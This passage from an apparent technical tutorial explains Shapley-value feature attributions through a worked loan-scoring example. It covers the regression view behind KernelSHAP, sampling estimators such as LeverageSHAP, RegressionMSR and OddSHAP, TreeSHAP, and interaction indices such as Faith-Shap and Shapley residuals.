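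Faigle and Grabisch (2018), in *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games*, put these results into a general framework. Every least-squares problem of this kind with linear constraints yields a linear rule for dividing the score, provided that a unique solution exists. The converse also holds: every linear rule solves some least-squares problem. The proof of the converse is almost trivial, since one can use the rule's own answer as the target. For example, adding the loan's features in the order income, history, tenure gives 6, 7 and 14, and those numbers minimize

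(φ1 − 6)² + (φ2 − 7)² + (φ3 − 14)².

The Shapley value is therefore not unique in being the solution to a regression. Theorem 2 is useful because its regression uses the model's scores as targets, so we can fit it without already knowing the Shapley values.

Faigle and Grabisch also correct an earlier claim that a unique solution exists for any weights. Some negative weights still give a unique solution, but weights of 1 on the loan's single-feature rows and −1 on its two-feature rows would make the denominator in the pairwise formula zero.

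Equation (5) in their paper has a misprint that could mislead anyone who programs the method from it. It gives the Shapley weight as C(M − 2, s − 1), but the weight should be proportional to the inverse of that number. With three features the mistake has no effect, because both versions weight the coalitions equally. With four features, the correct weights for coalitions of one, two and three features are ¼, ⅛ and ¼, while the printed formula gives 1, 2 and 1, so two-feature coalitions count twice as much as the others instead of half as much.

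Suppose a model with four features adds 12 points to its score only when features 1, 2 and 3 are all present. The correct weights give contributions of 4, 4, 4 and 0. The printed weights give 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 and 1.5, so the fourth feature gets credit even though it never changes the score. *KernelSHAP-IQ* and *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making* (2025) both give the correct weight. The latter also shows that the inverse binomial equals Lundberg and Lee's expression up to a constant factor, which doesn't affect the fit.

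### Eight methods as local approximations

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) extends the regression view beyond LIME and SHAP. It describes eight methods as ways to approximate a model near one input with a linear function. The methods differ in their loss and in their neighbourhood, meaning the altered inputs on which the two functions are compared. Some methods use squared error as the loss, while others use what the paper calls gradient matching, which compares the slopes of the two functions instead of their outputs.

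| Method | Altered inputs | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | random features set to zero, exponential kernel | squared error |
| KernelSHAP | random features set to zero, Shapley kernel | squared error |
| Occlusion | one feature at a time set to zero | squared error on the drop in score |
| C-LIME, a LIME for continuous inputs | normal noise added | squared error |
| SmoothGrad | normal noise added | gradient matching |
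| Vanilla Gradients | noise that shrinks towards zero | gradient matching |
| Integrated Gradients | the whole input multiplied by a random number from 0 to 1 | gradient matching |
| Gradient × Input | the same, with the number close to 1 | gradient matching |

For the loan, Occlusion would return 22, 21 and 14, the amounts by which the output drops when each feature is removed from the complete application. Han and colleagues' list of methods overlaps only partly with the six that Lundberg and Lee unified. It excludes DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation because these can give different explanations for two networks that compute the same function, which a method based only on approximating the function could not do.

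The framework fits the methods less closely in places than the table implies. KernelSHAP gives infinite weight to the empty and full feature sets. These weights can't serve as probabilities for drawing altered inputs, so the conditions at those two ends have to be imposed separately. Setting a feature to zero is also only one choice of reference input. However, in a test on 100 inputs, the framework's versions of the methods gave explanations that closely matched those from standard software.

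Han and colleagues then prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest maximum error that any linear function can achieve over all possible inputs. However well a linear explanation fits one neighbourhood, its maximum error in some other neighbourhood is at least d. They prove this by finding the input where the explanation's error is largest and building a neighbourhood that stretches from the original input to that one.

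For the loan table, d is 5 points, since every additive surrogate misses at least one of the eight scores by 5 points or more. Only the surrogate with a base score of 35 and contributions of 12, 11 and 4 keeps its largest error to exactly 5. The neighbourhood where an explanation does badly may not matter in practice. For example, a lender may never need a score for an application that consists of job tenure alone. But the theorem does imply that we can't call an explanation the best without naming the inputs on which it is supposed to be accurate.

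Which method does best in a comparison also depends on the choice of inputs. Han and colleagues explained neural networks trained on life-expectancy and home-loan data, then altered the features that each method had ranked highest or lowest and measured the change in output. When they set features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best. SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients did best when they added noise instead.

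They propose choosing among methods with a test called model recovery: if the model is linear, the explanation should return its weights. On continuous data, SmoothGrad, Vanilla Gradients and C-LIME pass. KernelSHAP and LIME fail because they return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. For the model f = 3·x1 + 2·x2 + 10 at the input (7, 5), with zeros as the reference, they return 21 and 10 instead of 3 and 2. But this failure is a weak argument against KernelSHAP. The weight 3 is the effect of raising x1 by one unit, but someone who wants to divide up a score needs the effect of having x1 at 7 instead of 0, which is 21.

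### Is the Shapley weighting the right one?

Lundberg and Lee present their kernel as a way to avoid LIME's heuristic choices, and it does follow from the axioms, including symmetry, which their list left out. None of the axioms requires the surrogate to fit the scores in the table closely, and in the loan example it doesn't. Over all eight rows, counted equally, the Shapley surrogate accounts for 26% of the variation in the scores, while the equally weighted fit accounts for 79%.

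Most of the loss comes from forcing completeness. If we keep the Shapley weights for the six middle rows but drop the two end conditions and fit the base score as well, the regression gives a base score of 38 and contributions of 8, 6 and 1. No middle row is then off by more than 1 point, and the sum of squared errors in those rows is 4, compared with 412 for the Shapley surrogate. But the full score is 53 instead of 67, and the contributions sum to only 15.

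The free fit's contributions fall 12 points short of the gap, and the Shapley values divide that shortfall equally, adding 4 points to each contribution. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem that extends this pattern to all semi-values, which average marginal contributions with weights set by coalition size and include the Shapley and Banzhaf values. By this theorem, each semi-value is a weighted least-squares fit to the middle rows, with a free base score, plus a constant that is the same for every feature. The middle rows therefore determine the differences between contributions, and completeness determines only their total.

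Completeness therefore can't improve a ranking, since adding the same number to every contribution leaves the order unchanged. Li and colleagues judge a ranking by adding features from the highest contribution to the lowest and summing the scores after each addition. If the scores were additive, this order would give the largest possible sum. They cite earlier experiments in which other semi-values often did better than Shapley values on practical tasks. They also prove that altering a table can change its best order without changing its Shapley values. In an example with four players, the Shapley order is the best for each of two tables but the worst for their sum.

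Their alternative satisfies neither linearity nor completeness. It lets the base score vary and minimizes other measures of error, such as the largest error in any row. For the loan, this produces the surrogate with contributions of 12, 11 and 4. The measure of error is again a choice, and the ranking test is better suited to picking helpful features than to explaining a score to an applicant.

There is good reason to give the complete application so much weight, because its score is the only one in the table that does not depend on a rule for filling in missing values. The equally weighted explanation gets this score wrong by 7.5 points, which is strange when this is the score it is meant to explain. The case for matching the empty score exactly is weaker, because that score does depend on the rule, but without an exact match the contributions would not add up to the difference between the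 two scores.

An applicant who asks how the 27 points came about therefore needs the Shapley surrogate, which is fixed at both ends. A lender who wants to predict the score of an application without a repayment history should not use it, because the equally weighted surrogate is closer to the model in that case. For income and tenure alone, the model gives 46 points, the equally weighted surrogate 50.5 and the Shapley surrogate 57.

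## How are contributions estimated when there are too many coalitions to score?

The exact Shapley value needs a score for every coalition, and each extra feature doubles the number of coalitions. Communities and Crime, a US dataset that researchers often use to test estimators, has 101 features, so one prediction would need about 2.5 × 10^30 scores. Software therefore scores a few hundred or a few thousand coalitions and estimates the contributions from them. The usual measure of computing work is the number of coalitions scored, or "calls", because running the model normally takes much longer than the arithmetic that follows.

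### Random orders

The Shapley value is an average over all orders in which the features can enter, so one can estimate it from a random sample of orders. The first order requires M + 1 calls, and each later one requires at most M − 1 because all orders share the empty and full scores.

In the loan example, income gets 6, 10 or 22 points depending on the order, and the standard deviation is 7.2. The average over 100 random orders has a standard error of 0.7, and halving the error takes four times as many orders.

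Running each order both forwards and backwards reduces the noise. The order income, history, tenure gives income 6 points and its reverse gives 22, an average of 14. Over all such pairs, the variance of income's average is 8, compared with 26 for two orders drawn independently. A reversed order passes through the complements of the original coalitions, which are the sets of features those coalitions leave out.

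Other estimators draw random coalitions instead of orders. If a coalition is scored with and without income, the two scores help estimate only income's contribution. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) describes maximum sample reuse, in which every score counts towards every feature's estimate, positively if the coalition contains the feature and negatively if it doesn't. However, the noise in these estimates depends on the size of the scores rather than on the differences between them, so adding 1,000 points to every loan score would make the estimates much noisier without changing the Shapley values.

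### KernelSHAP on a sample of coalitions

KernelSHAP also uses each score for every feature, through the weighted regression from the previous section. It draws coalitions with probability proportional to the Shapley kernel, scores them, and fits the additive surrogate by least squares. Because it draws coalitions with large weights more often, it counts each draw equally in the fit. The surrogate still matches the scores of the empty and full coalitions exactly.

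The contributions therefore sum to the gap even if the sample is far too small. Suppose KernelSHAP scores only two of the six middle rows of the loan table, income alone (46) and repayment history alone (43). The best fit gives income 6 points and history 3, and job tenure gets the remaining 18 because completeness requires a total of 27. The true values are 12, 10 and 5, so the feature with the smallest contribution appears to have the largest.

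The surrogate also matches all four scores it was fitted to, so checking its fit on the sampled coalitions would not reveal the error. A different pair of coalitions can even give a contribution the wrong sign. Scoring income with history (53) and income with tenure (46) gives contributions of −8 for income, 21 for history and 14 for tenure, which again sum to 27.

### Why pairing coalitions helps

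A common remedy is to also score the complement of every sampled coalition. For the first sample above, this adds history with tenure (45) and income with tenure (46). The contributions become 14, 12 and 1, and the sum of squared errors falls from 254 to 24.

Part of that improvement comes from having twice as many scores. A fairer comparison uses every possible set of four middle rows. The three sets made up of two complementary pairs all have a squared error of 24. The other twelve range from 8 to 146, with an average of 73. Pairing therefore gives a lower average error and a much more predictable one, although four of the other twelve sets have errors below 24.

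It helps because the surrogate's scores for a coalition and its complement always add up to 40 + 67 = 107, whatever the contributions are, since every feature appears in exactly one of the two. The regression therefore depends only on the difference between the two actual scores, not on their sum. Income alone scores 46, 1 point more than history with tenure. If income's contribution is 1 point more than the other two together, and all three sum to 27, it must be 14.

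The Shapley value depends only on the same differences, as Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) show in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*. For income:

φ1 = ⅓(67 − 40) + ⅓(46 − 45) + ⅙(53 − 40) + ⅙(46 − 43) = 12.

Adding 100 points to the scores for both income alone and history with tenure would not change any of the contributions. But if an unpaired sample included only the first coalition, the 100 points would be attributed to income in the estimate. Sampling the two coalitions as a pair removes this source of error.

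Fumagalli and colleagues had already proved a special case in *PolySHAP*. With paired samples, KernelSHAP gives exactly the same estimates as a regression that also has a term for every two-feature interaction. This holds if the sample has enough coalitions for the bigger regression to have a unique solution. The four loan coalitions are too few, but they still illustrate the idea. Without the 12-point bonus that the model adds when all three features are present, the true contributions would be 8, 6 and 1, and the four coalitions would give these values exactly. All the error in the estimates of 14, 12 and 1 therefore comes from the three-way interaction.

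They also conjectured that the pattern continues, so that with paired samples, adding four-feature interactions to a regression that already has all the three-feature ones changes nothing. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* proves this for every odd interaction size and the even size after it. Pairing isn't guaranteed to help, because m calls then provide only m/2 independent observations, but it reduced the error on every dataset in the paper's experiments.

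### PolySHAP

PolySHAP puts interactions into the regression explicitly. The user chooses which interactions to include, for example all pairs and triples. The algorithm samples and scores coalitions, then fits a polynomial in the presence indicators, with one coefficient per feature and one per chosen interaction. The coefficients must sum to the gap. Finally, PolySHAP divides each interaction's coefficient equally among its members:

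φ_i = c_i + Σ c_T/|T|,

where c_i is the coefficient of feature i, and the sum runs over the chosen interactions T that contain i.

With all six middle rows of the loan table and all three pairs, the fit is as follows.

| Term | Coefficient |
| --- | --- |
| income | 4 |
| repayment history | 1 |
| job tenure | −2 |
| income and history | 10 |
| income and tenure | 6 |
| history and tenure | 8 |

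Income gets 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, history gets 1 + 5 + 4 = 10 and tenure gets −2 + 3 + 4 = 5. These are the exact Shapley values, even though the polynomial has no term for the three-way interaction and misses each middle row by 2 points. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the regression always gives the exact Shapley values when it includes all the coalitions, whichever interactions the user selects. When it includes only a sample of them, the interaction terms help because they fit the scores more closely and leave less unexplained variation to distort the contributions.

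Since pairing already accounts for two-feature interactions, explicit interaction terms help only when they involve three or more features. The regression needs at least as many model calls as terms, and the number of terms grows quickly. Including all terms up to triples gives 469 terms for 14 features and 171,801 for 101. Too many terms can also increase the error. On a sentiment model that read 14-word-piece excerpts of film reviews, adding all the four-feature interactions to an unpaired regression raised the mean squared error more than fiftyfold.

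*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* proposes OddSHAP, which avoids most of these terms. OddSHAP rewrites the polynomial so that terms with an even number of features have no effect on the Shapley values. It then fits decision trees to the sampled scores to find the largest interactions among an odd number of features, and runs the regression on those interactions and the single features. With 10,000 calls, this reduced the error at least sixfold compared with the same regression without interactions.

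### Which coalitions to draw

KernelSHAP's sampling probabilities are a heuristic. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) replaces them with leverage scores, a standard measure of how much a regression depends on each row. A row has high leverage when few other rows contain the same information.

Computing leverage scores normally requires the whole table, but in the Shapley regression a coalition with s features has leverage 1/C(M, s). The leverages of all coalitions of one size therefore add up to 1, so one can sample by leverage by drawing a size from 1 to M − 1 uniformly at random, then a random coalition of that size. With 100 features, about 20% of KernelSHAP's draws are coalitions that contain only one feature or lack just one, compared with 2% under leverage sampling. The regression then reweights the draws so that it still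 estimates the Shapley values.

Musco and Witter's method, LeverageSHAP, combines this with pairing and avoids drawing the same coalition twice. They prove that the number of calls it needs grows only slightly faster than the number of features, in proportion to

M log(M/δ) + M/(εδ).

With this many calls, the surrogate's weighted squared error over the whole table is at most 1 + ε times the smallest possible error, with probability at least 1 − δ.

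This guarantee applies to the regression's objective, and the contributions can be noticeably inaccurate even when the objective is nearly optimal. For the loan, the true Shapley values give a sum of squared errors of 412 over the six middle rows. The estimate of 14, 12 and 1 gives 460, only 12% more, but it assigns tenure one point instead of five.

Musco and Witter also show that the squared error of the estimated contributions, relative to the squared size of the true contributions, is at most εγ. γ is the ratio of the best additive surrogate's error to the variation it explains. Strong interactions make γ large, and for the loan it is about 8. In their experiments, all the regression-based estimators became less accurate as γ grew.

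The released software fixes the number of coalitions of each size instead of leaving it to chance. Musco and Witter believe the guarantee still holds for this version but have not proved it.

### Fitting trees to the scores, then correcting them

A surrogate used for estimation doesn't have to be additive or polynomial. It only has to be a function whose Shapley values are easy to compute, and decision trees qualify. But a tree model fitted to a sample of scores will usually be wrong somewhere, and its Shapley values will then be wrong too. RegressionMSR, from Witter and colleagues, estimates that error and removes it. By linearity,

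φ_i(v) = φ_i(f) + φ_i(v − f),

where f is the fitted tree model. The method computes the first term exactly and estimates the second from the differences between the sampled scores and the trees' predictions, using maximum sample reuse.

Suppose the trees match every loan score except the one for income and history together, where they predict 50 instead of 53. The trees' Shapley values are 11.5, 9.5 and 6. The difference between the scores and the trees' predictions is 3 for that coalition and 0 for all others, so the Shapley values of the differences are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. Adding these to the trees' values recovers the exact values of 12, 10 and 5. If only a sample of coalitions is scored, the correction is an estimate, but its noise depends on the size of the trees' errors instead of the size of the scores.

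Trees fit the scores they were trained on too closely, so the differences between their predictions and those scores are too small. RegressionMSR therefore splits the sample into ten parts, trains on nine and measures the differences on the tenth, then repeats this for each part. This makes its estimates unbiased, unlike KernelSHAP's. Skipping the split is faster, but the error is typically 1.8 times as large.

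Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, show that many of these estimators have the same leading error term. For m independently drawn coalitions, the squared error summed over the features is approximately

(1/m) Σ_i Var[ (a_i(S)/q(S)) × (v(S) − h(S)) ].

Here q(S) is the probability of drawing coalition S, and a_i(S) is the coefficient of its score in feature i's Shapley value. For the coalition of income and history, the coefficient is ⅙ for each of those two features and −⅓ for the third. The function h is the estimator's approximation of the table. Plain sample reuse sets h = 0, KernelSHAP implicitly uses the best additive surrogate, PolySHAP uses its polynomial, and RegressionMSR uses its trees.

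The formula implies that choosing a better h or drawing more often where the remaining differences matter most can reduce the error. Liu and colleagues' estimator, EASE, does both. It uses 20% of its calls on a pilot sample to identify which coalition sizes have large remaining differences, then draws those sizes more often. In simulated games, its advantage over RegressionMSR shrank as simple interactions explained more of the scores, since this left less for the extra draws to correct.

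### How accurate are the estimates?

To measure an estimator's error, researchers need the true Shapley values or a close substitute. Most tests use inputs with few enough features to score every coalition, or models for which an exact algorithm exists, usually tree ensembles. Neither was possible in two tasks that assign value to training data from 50 sources, so Liu and colleagues compared the estimates with a separate estimate based on 4,000 calls per source.

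| Estimator | Calls per feature | Test cases | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeverageSHAP | 10 | boosted trees on eight datasets | about half the error of the SHAP library's KernelSHAP |
| RegressionMSR with trees | 40 | neural networks and random forests on eight datasets | error 3.4 times lower than LeverageSHAP's, 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and 11 times lower than that of random orders |
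| OddSHAP | about 100 | a text model, an image model and boosted trees on six datasets | average rank of 1.5 among 11 estimators, ahead of RegressionMSR at 2.6 |
| EASE | up to 200 | six tasks, including two that value training data | lowest error over most of the range |

The first two rows give the squared error relative to the squared size of the true contributions. On Communities and Crime, LeverageSHAP's mean error was 0.0139 with 10 calls per feature, which corresponds to an error of about 12% in the contributions taken together. RegressionMSR's error averaged 0.000135, or about 1%, over its eight datasets with 40 calls per feature. With few calls, RegressionMSR did worse than KernelSHAP because the trees had too little data to learn from.

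Fumagalli and colleagues compared estimators on 15 tasks, using 30 predictions per task. The next table gives the mean squared errors for six of those tasks, as percentages of unpaired KernelSHAP's error with the same number of calls. Their KernelSHAP draws coalitions by leverage score.

| Task | Features | Paired KernelSHAP | Paired PolySHAP with all triples | Paired RegressionMSR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
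| California Housing | 8 | 13% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Adult Census | 14 | 9% | 0.1% | 5% |
| Film-review sentiment | 14 | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| Real Estate | 15 | 19% | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| NHANES, a health survey | 79 | 22% | too many terms | 4% |
| Communities and Crime | 101 | 16% | too many terms | 17% |

The gains are smallest for the sentiment model, the only neural network among these six. The others are random forests, which generally favours RegressionMSR because it fits trees itself. Communities and Crime is an exception, where the fitted trees approximated the scores poorly and RegressionMSR did no better than paired KernelSHAP. The contrast between tree models and neural networks is stronger for FFD-RD, a design that assumes interactions among five or more features are zero. In the OddSHAP comparison, it had the lowest error on a breast-cancer dataset with boosted trees, but its error on the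 sentiment model was about 35 times OddSHAP's. Results from tree models are therefore a poor guide to how many calls a neural network needs.

### Using the model's structure

Sampling is unnecessary for some models because their contributions can be computed exactly. Exact algorithms exist for linear models, nearest-neighbour methods, some graph networks and tree ensembles. The algorithm for tree ensembles, TreeSHAP, is the most widely used.

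For tree models, exact Shapley values can be computed leaf by leaf against a fixed reference input. At each split in a tree, the input and the reference either follow the same branch, in which case the feature doesn't matter there, or follow different branches. Reaching a given leaf therefore requires p features to be present and q to be absent, and the remaining features are irrelevant to that leaf. If the leaf's value is u, it adds u(p − 1)!q!/(p + q)! to the contribution of each feature that must be present and subtracts u·p!(q − 1)!/(p + q)! from that of each feature that must be absent. For example, a 12-point leaf that requires income and history but not tenure gives them 2, 2 and −4. Adding up the leaves of all the trees gives the exact Shapley values, and the work grows with the number of leaves instead of the number of coalitions. Averaging the results over the background rows gives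 the values for the marginal rule.

"Exact" here means exact for one value function. When a split tests an absent feature, another version of TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights each by its share of the training data. The PolySHAP experiments used this version to compute the true values for tabular data, while the OddSHAP experiments used the marginal version. The two versions can give different contributions for the same prediction.

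Deep SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in 2017, applies a similar idea to neural networks. It computes Shapley values for the network's simple components and passes them back from layer to layer, as DeepLIFT does. This is fast, but the result may not be exact even when the values for each component are. In the earlier example of f = max(0, x1 + x2 − 2), combining the exact values for the sum and the cut-off gives 4.5 and 1.5 instead of the Shapley values 5 and 1.

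People who need to explain many predictions of the same model can also train a second network to output the contributions directly. They can train it by minimizing KernelSHAP's regression loss over many inputs and coalitions, which doesn't require true Shapley values. Each new explanation then takes a single run of the network. Musco and Witter regard this as a separate problem from their own because it uses information from other inputs, whereas LeverageSHAP handles each input independently. The approach is worthwhile only if the time saved on explanations justifies the time spent on training, and the network may be inaccurate for unusual inputs.

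### What to report with an estimate

An estimated contribution should be reported with the number of calls used to produce it. Under the marginal rule, each call runs the model many times. For a loan model with twenty features, 100 random orders require up to 1,902 calls, or about 95,000 runs with 50 background applicants.

An estimated explanation also needs a sampling error. With random orders, one can estimate this error from the spread between orders. With KernelSHAP, one can repeat the estimation with new random draws, but this measures only scatter, not bias. If the explanation ranks features, the error of the difference between their contributions matters too. Completeness tends to make that error larger, because points wrongly taken from one feature must go to others. After 100 random orders, the standard errors for income and history in the loan example are 0.7 and 0.8, but the standard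 error of their difference is 1.4. The true difference is 2 points, so 100 orders may not be enough to tell which feature contributed more.

The report should also state the value function, including the reference input or background data, because more model calls can't correct an unsuitable choice. For example, a lender might write that income contributed 12 points with a standard error of 0.7, based on 100 random orders and a marginal average over 50 approved applicants.

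## What does an additive explanation leave out when features interact?

Scoring more coalitions brings an estimate closer to the exact contributions of 12, 10 and 5 points. But even the exact contributions describe the loan model badly when only some of the features are present. The next table compares the model's scores with those of the Shapley surrogate, 40 + 12z1 + 10z2 + 5z3.

| Features kept | Loan model | Shapley surrogate | Error |
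| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| income | 46 | 52 | 6 |
| repayment history | 43 | 50 | 7 |
| job tenure | 40 | 45 | 5 |
| income, repayment history | 53 | 62 | 9 |
| income, job tenure | 46 | 57 | 11 |
| repayment history, job tenure | 45 | 55 | 10 |
| all three | 67 | 67 | 0 |

Infinitely many tables of scores share any one set of Shapley values. Suppose, for example, that a second lender's model is itself additive and adds 12, 10 and 5 points to a base of 40. Its scores would match the surrogate column, and its explanation would be identical to the first lender's. But without a repayment history, the applicant would lose 10 points with the second lender and 21 with the first.

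*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two models, x1 + x2 + x3 and x1 + 2·x2·x3, with independent, standard normal features. At the input (1, 1, 1), both models return 3 and every feature's contribution is 1. But raising x2 from 1 to 2 increases the first model's output to 4 and the second's to 5.

### Where the interactions go

The bonuses used earlier to prove that the Shapley value is unique also give an exact formula for the loan table:

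v = 40 + 6z1 + 3z2 + 4z1z2 + 2z2z3 + 12z1z2z3.

A product such as z1z2 equals 1 only when both features are present. Its coefficient is what the pair adds beyond the two separate effects, here 53 − 46 − 43 + 40 = 4. Game theorists call these coefficients Harsanyi dividends or the Möbius transform.

An additive surrogate has no product terms, so the Shapley value divides each product's coefficient equally among the features in it, as in the uniqueness proof. This gives income a contribution of 6 + 4/2 + 12/3 = 12.

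The errors in the table arise because the surrogate adds a feature's share of an interaction even when the other features are missing. For income alone, it includes 2 points from the interaction with history and 4 from the three-way interaction. The model adds neither, so the surrogate's score is 6 points too high. Every error is positive because all the loan's interactions are positive. For "1 OR 1", the interaction is negative, and the surrogate gives ½ for a single input instead of the correct 1.

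### Is an equal split fair?

In their earlier critique of Shapley-based explanations, Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies d independent features, each with an average of zero. If any feature is missing, the average output is zero, so every feature gets the same contribution, f(x)/d, whatever its own value. For the input (10, 1, 1), the output is 10 and each contribution is 3⅓. But adding 1 to the first feature raises the output to 11, while adding 1 to the second raises it to 20.

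The equal contributions poorly predict how the score changes when a feature's value changes. However, it is hard to find a better way to divide the score using only this table, because removing any of the three features reduces the score to zero, and none of the eight scores shows which feature supplied the factor of 10.

The case for an equal split is less clear-cut for the loan because no two of its features are interchangeable. Splitting the 12-point interaction equally requires treating it as a separate table, which the linearity axiom allows. Kumar and colleagues object that the sum of two games has little meaning, and cite a textbook that calls the axiom "mathematically convenient".

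One alternative is to split each interaction in proportion to the features' separate effects, which are 6, 3 and 0. The contributions would then be 16⅔, 10⅓ and 0. They still sum to 27, but job tenure gets nothing even though removing it lowers the applicant's score by 14 points. This rule also fails Young's monotonicity condition, because income's share depends on what history adds alone. Young's theorem leads to the equal split without assuming linearity, so rejecting linearity is not enough to reject that split.

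### Interactions that cancel

A feature can decide the model's output and still receive a contribution of zero. *Shapley Residuals* describes an invented admissions model, f = g + d − 2gd, where g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and d is 1 or −1 depending on the department. The model admits applicants with a positive score. A woman who applies to department 1 scores 0 and is rejected, while a man who applies there scores 2 and is admitted.

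If g and d are independent and average zero, the woman's table is z1 + z2 − 2z1z2. Gender gets 1 from its separate effect and −1 from its half of the interaction, so its contribution is zero, as is the department's.

Real data can produce similar cancellation. Kumar and colleagues trained a small decision tree to predict whether an office was occupied from the light level and the hour. The average prediction was 0.24. For one input, keeping only the light level raised it to 0.40 and keeping only the hour gave 0.25, but keeping both gave 0.01. Light therefore adds 0.16 if it comes first and subtracts 0.24 if it comes second, so its average contribution is −0.04.

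### Measuring the loss

The simplest check is to compare the surrogate with the model on scored coalitions. This check is needed even when completeness holds. The loan's Shapley surrogate satisfies completeness exactly but accounts for only 26% of the variation in the scores. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026), which estimates Shapley values from a more flexible surrogate, reports fit separately from completeness error and measures fit on both training and test data.

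Shapley residuals measure what an additive explanation leaves out for each feature. In the calculation, the eight loan scores are at the corners of a cube, and moving along an edge adds one feature. The four edges that add income have marginal contributions of 6, 10, 6 and 22 points. Least squares then gives new corner scores whose changes are as close as possible to those four numbers on income's edges and to zero on the other eight edges. The new scores rise by 12 points from the empty corner to the full one, which is income's Shapley value. The errors left on the edges are income's residual.

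For income, the squared errors sum to 92 and the squared marginal contributions sum to 656. The square root of their ratio is the relative residual, 0.37. The relative residual is 0.45 for history and 0.61 for tenure, so tenure's contribution of 5 is the least adequate summary of the three. A residual is zero only if the feature adds the same amount to every coalition.

Groups of features have residuals too. In the model x1 + 2·x2·x3, x2 and x3 each have a nonzero residual, but the residual of the pair is zero, which means that the two interact only with each other. The calculation uses the full table, which limits it to about 20 to 30 features.

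The rule for absent features can create interactions. In the earlier example, f = x1 with a correlated feature x2, the marginal table is 2z1, but the conditional table is 2z1 + 1.6z2 − 1.6z1z2. The interaction is negative because the two features carry overlapping information about the output, although the model uses only x1. A large residual under the conditional rule can therefore come from correlated features, even if the model has no interactions.

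### Faith-Shap

Including interactions in the explanation reduces the loss. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, do this by extending the regression behind KernelSHAP. They choose a maximum group size ℓ and give a contribution φ_T to every group T of up to ℓ features. The contributions minimize

Σ_S π(s) [v(S) − Σ φ_T]²,

where the inner sum includes the base score and every group contained in S. The weights π(s) are the Shapley kernel. With ℓ = 1, the result is the ordinary Shapley values.

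With ℓ = 2, the loan's contributions are the coefficients of the earlier PolySHAP fit, because PolySHAP extends Faith-Shap to any chosen set of interactions. Adding the pairs reduces the sum of squared errors from 412 to 24.

Faith-Shap distributes the 12 points of the three-way interaction by adding 6 to each of the three pairs and subtracting 2 from each of the three single features, for a total of 18 − 6 = 12. This is why tenure has a contribution of −2, although adding it never lowers the score. The −2 can only be interpreted together with the pairs that include tenure.

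Tsai and colleagues extend the four Shapley axioms to groups of features. Completeness requires the contributions of all the groups to sum to the gap, and the null player axiom gives zero to every group that contains a feature with no effect. These axioms don't determine a unique answer for groups, so Tsai and colleagues also require the contributions to solve a weighted regression whose weights are positive and, except possibly at the two ends, finite. Faith-Shap is the only method that meets this requirement and all four axioms.

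Other measures, usually called interaction indices, treat the three-way interaction differently:

| Index, up to pairs | Income | History | Tenure | Income, history | Income, tenure | History, tenure | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faith-Shap | 4 | 1 | −2 | 10 | 6 | 8 | 27 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 6 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 27 |
| Shapley interaction | 12 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 6 | 8 | 51 |
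| Faith-Banzhaf | 3 | 0 | −3 | 10 | 6 | 8 | 24 |

Shapley–Taylor leaves the separate effects unchanged and divides the 12 points among the pairs. It satisfies the same four axioms as Faith-Shap, but its surrogate is 4 points too high for every pair. The Shapley interaction index lists each pair's average interaction next to the ordinary Shapley values, which already include half of it, so the total is too high. Faith-Banzhaf weights all eight rows equally. Its base score is 41.5, and it misses every row by 1.5 points, including the complete application.

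Tsai and colleagues illustrate the difference between Faith-Shap and Shapley–Taylor with a team of eleven people. One person alone produces nothing. Larger groups produce 1 unit per person minus 0.2 for every pair, so five people produce 3 units and all eleven produce 0. The Shapley values and the Shapley–Taylor contributions up to pairs are all zero. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, which predicts 2.84 units for a team of five but 0.95 instead of 0 for one person.

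When Faith-Shap was applied to a model that classifies film reviews, "never" and "forgot" each had a negative contribution in one review, but their interaction was strongly positive, at 0.818.

### The cost of more terms

The number of terms grows quickly with the group size. With 20 features, there are 210 terms up to pairs, 1,350 up to triples and 6,195 up to groups of four. The extra terms make the explanation harder to read and compute.

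Interaction terms for pairs of features are feasible to estimate. On 15-word film reviews, Faith-Shap needed 887 model evaluations to bring the mean squared error of these terms below 0.001, compared with 2,781 for Shapley–Taylor and 3,960 for the Shapley interaction index. These counts also depend on the estimation methods, since Tsai and colleagues used regression for Faith-Shap and random orders for the others.

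Kim and Lee (2026), in *TT-FSI*, computed exact Faith-Shap values for 20 features and groups of up to three in about eight seconds. But their algorithm needs all 1,048,576 coalition scores. They averaged each score over 100 background rows, so computing them all takes about 105 million model runs. They put the practical limit at about 25 features.

For larger inputs, *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) fits decision trees to a sample of scores and computes the trees' interactions exactly. The method, ProxySHAP, can then correct for the trees' errors, as RegressionMSR does for single features. Over 54 datasets, ProxySHAP was more accurate than the previous best estimators, including KernelSHAP-IQ. But the correction is noisier for larger groups of features, and it can make the estimates worse for groups of three or more. Thies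 and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features.

### Models without interactions

An additive explanation can be exact for a model that is far from linear. A generalised additive model, such as x1² + sin(x2), is a sum of functions of one feature each, and these functions can take any shape. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove that Shapley values under the marginal rule recover each function exactly, minus its average, even if the features are correlated. The conditional rule guarantees this only for independent features. In a test on a trained model of this kind, one feature's KernelSHAP values matched the model's function for that feature almost exactly.

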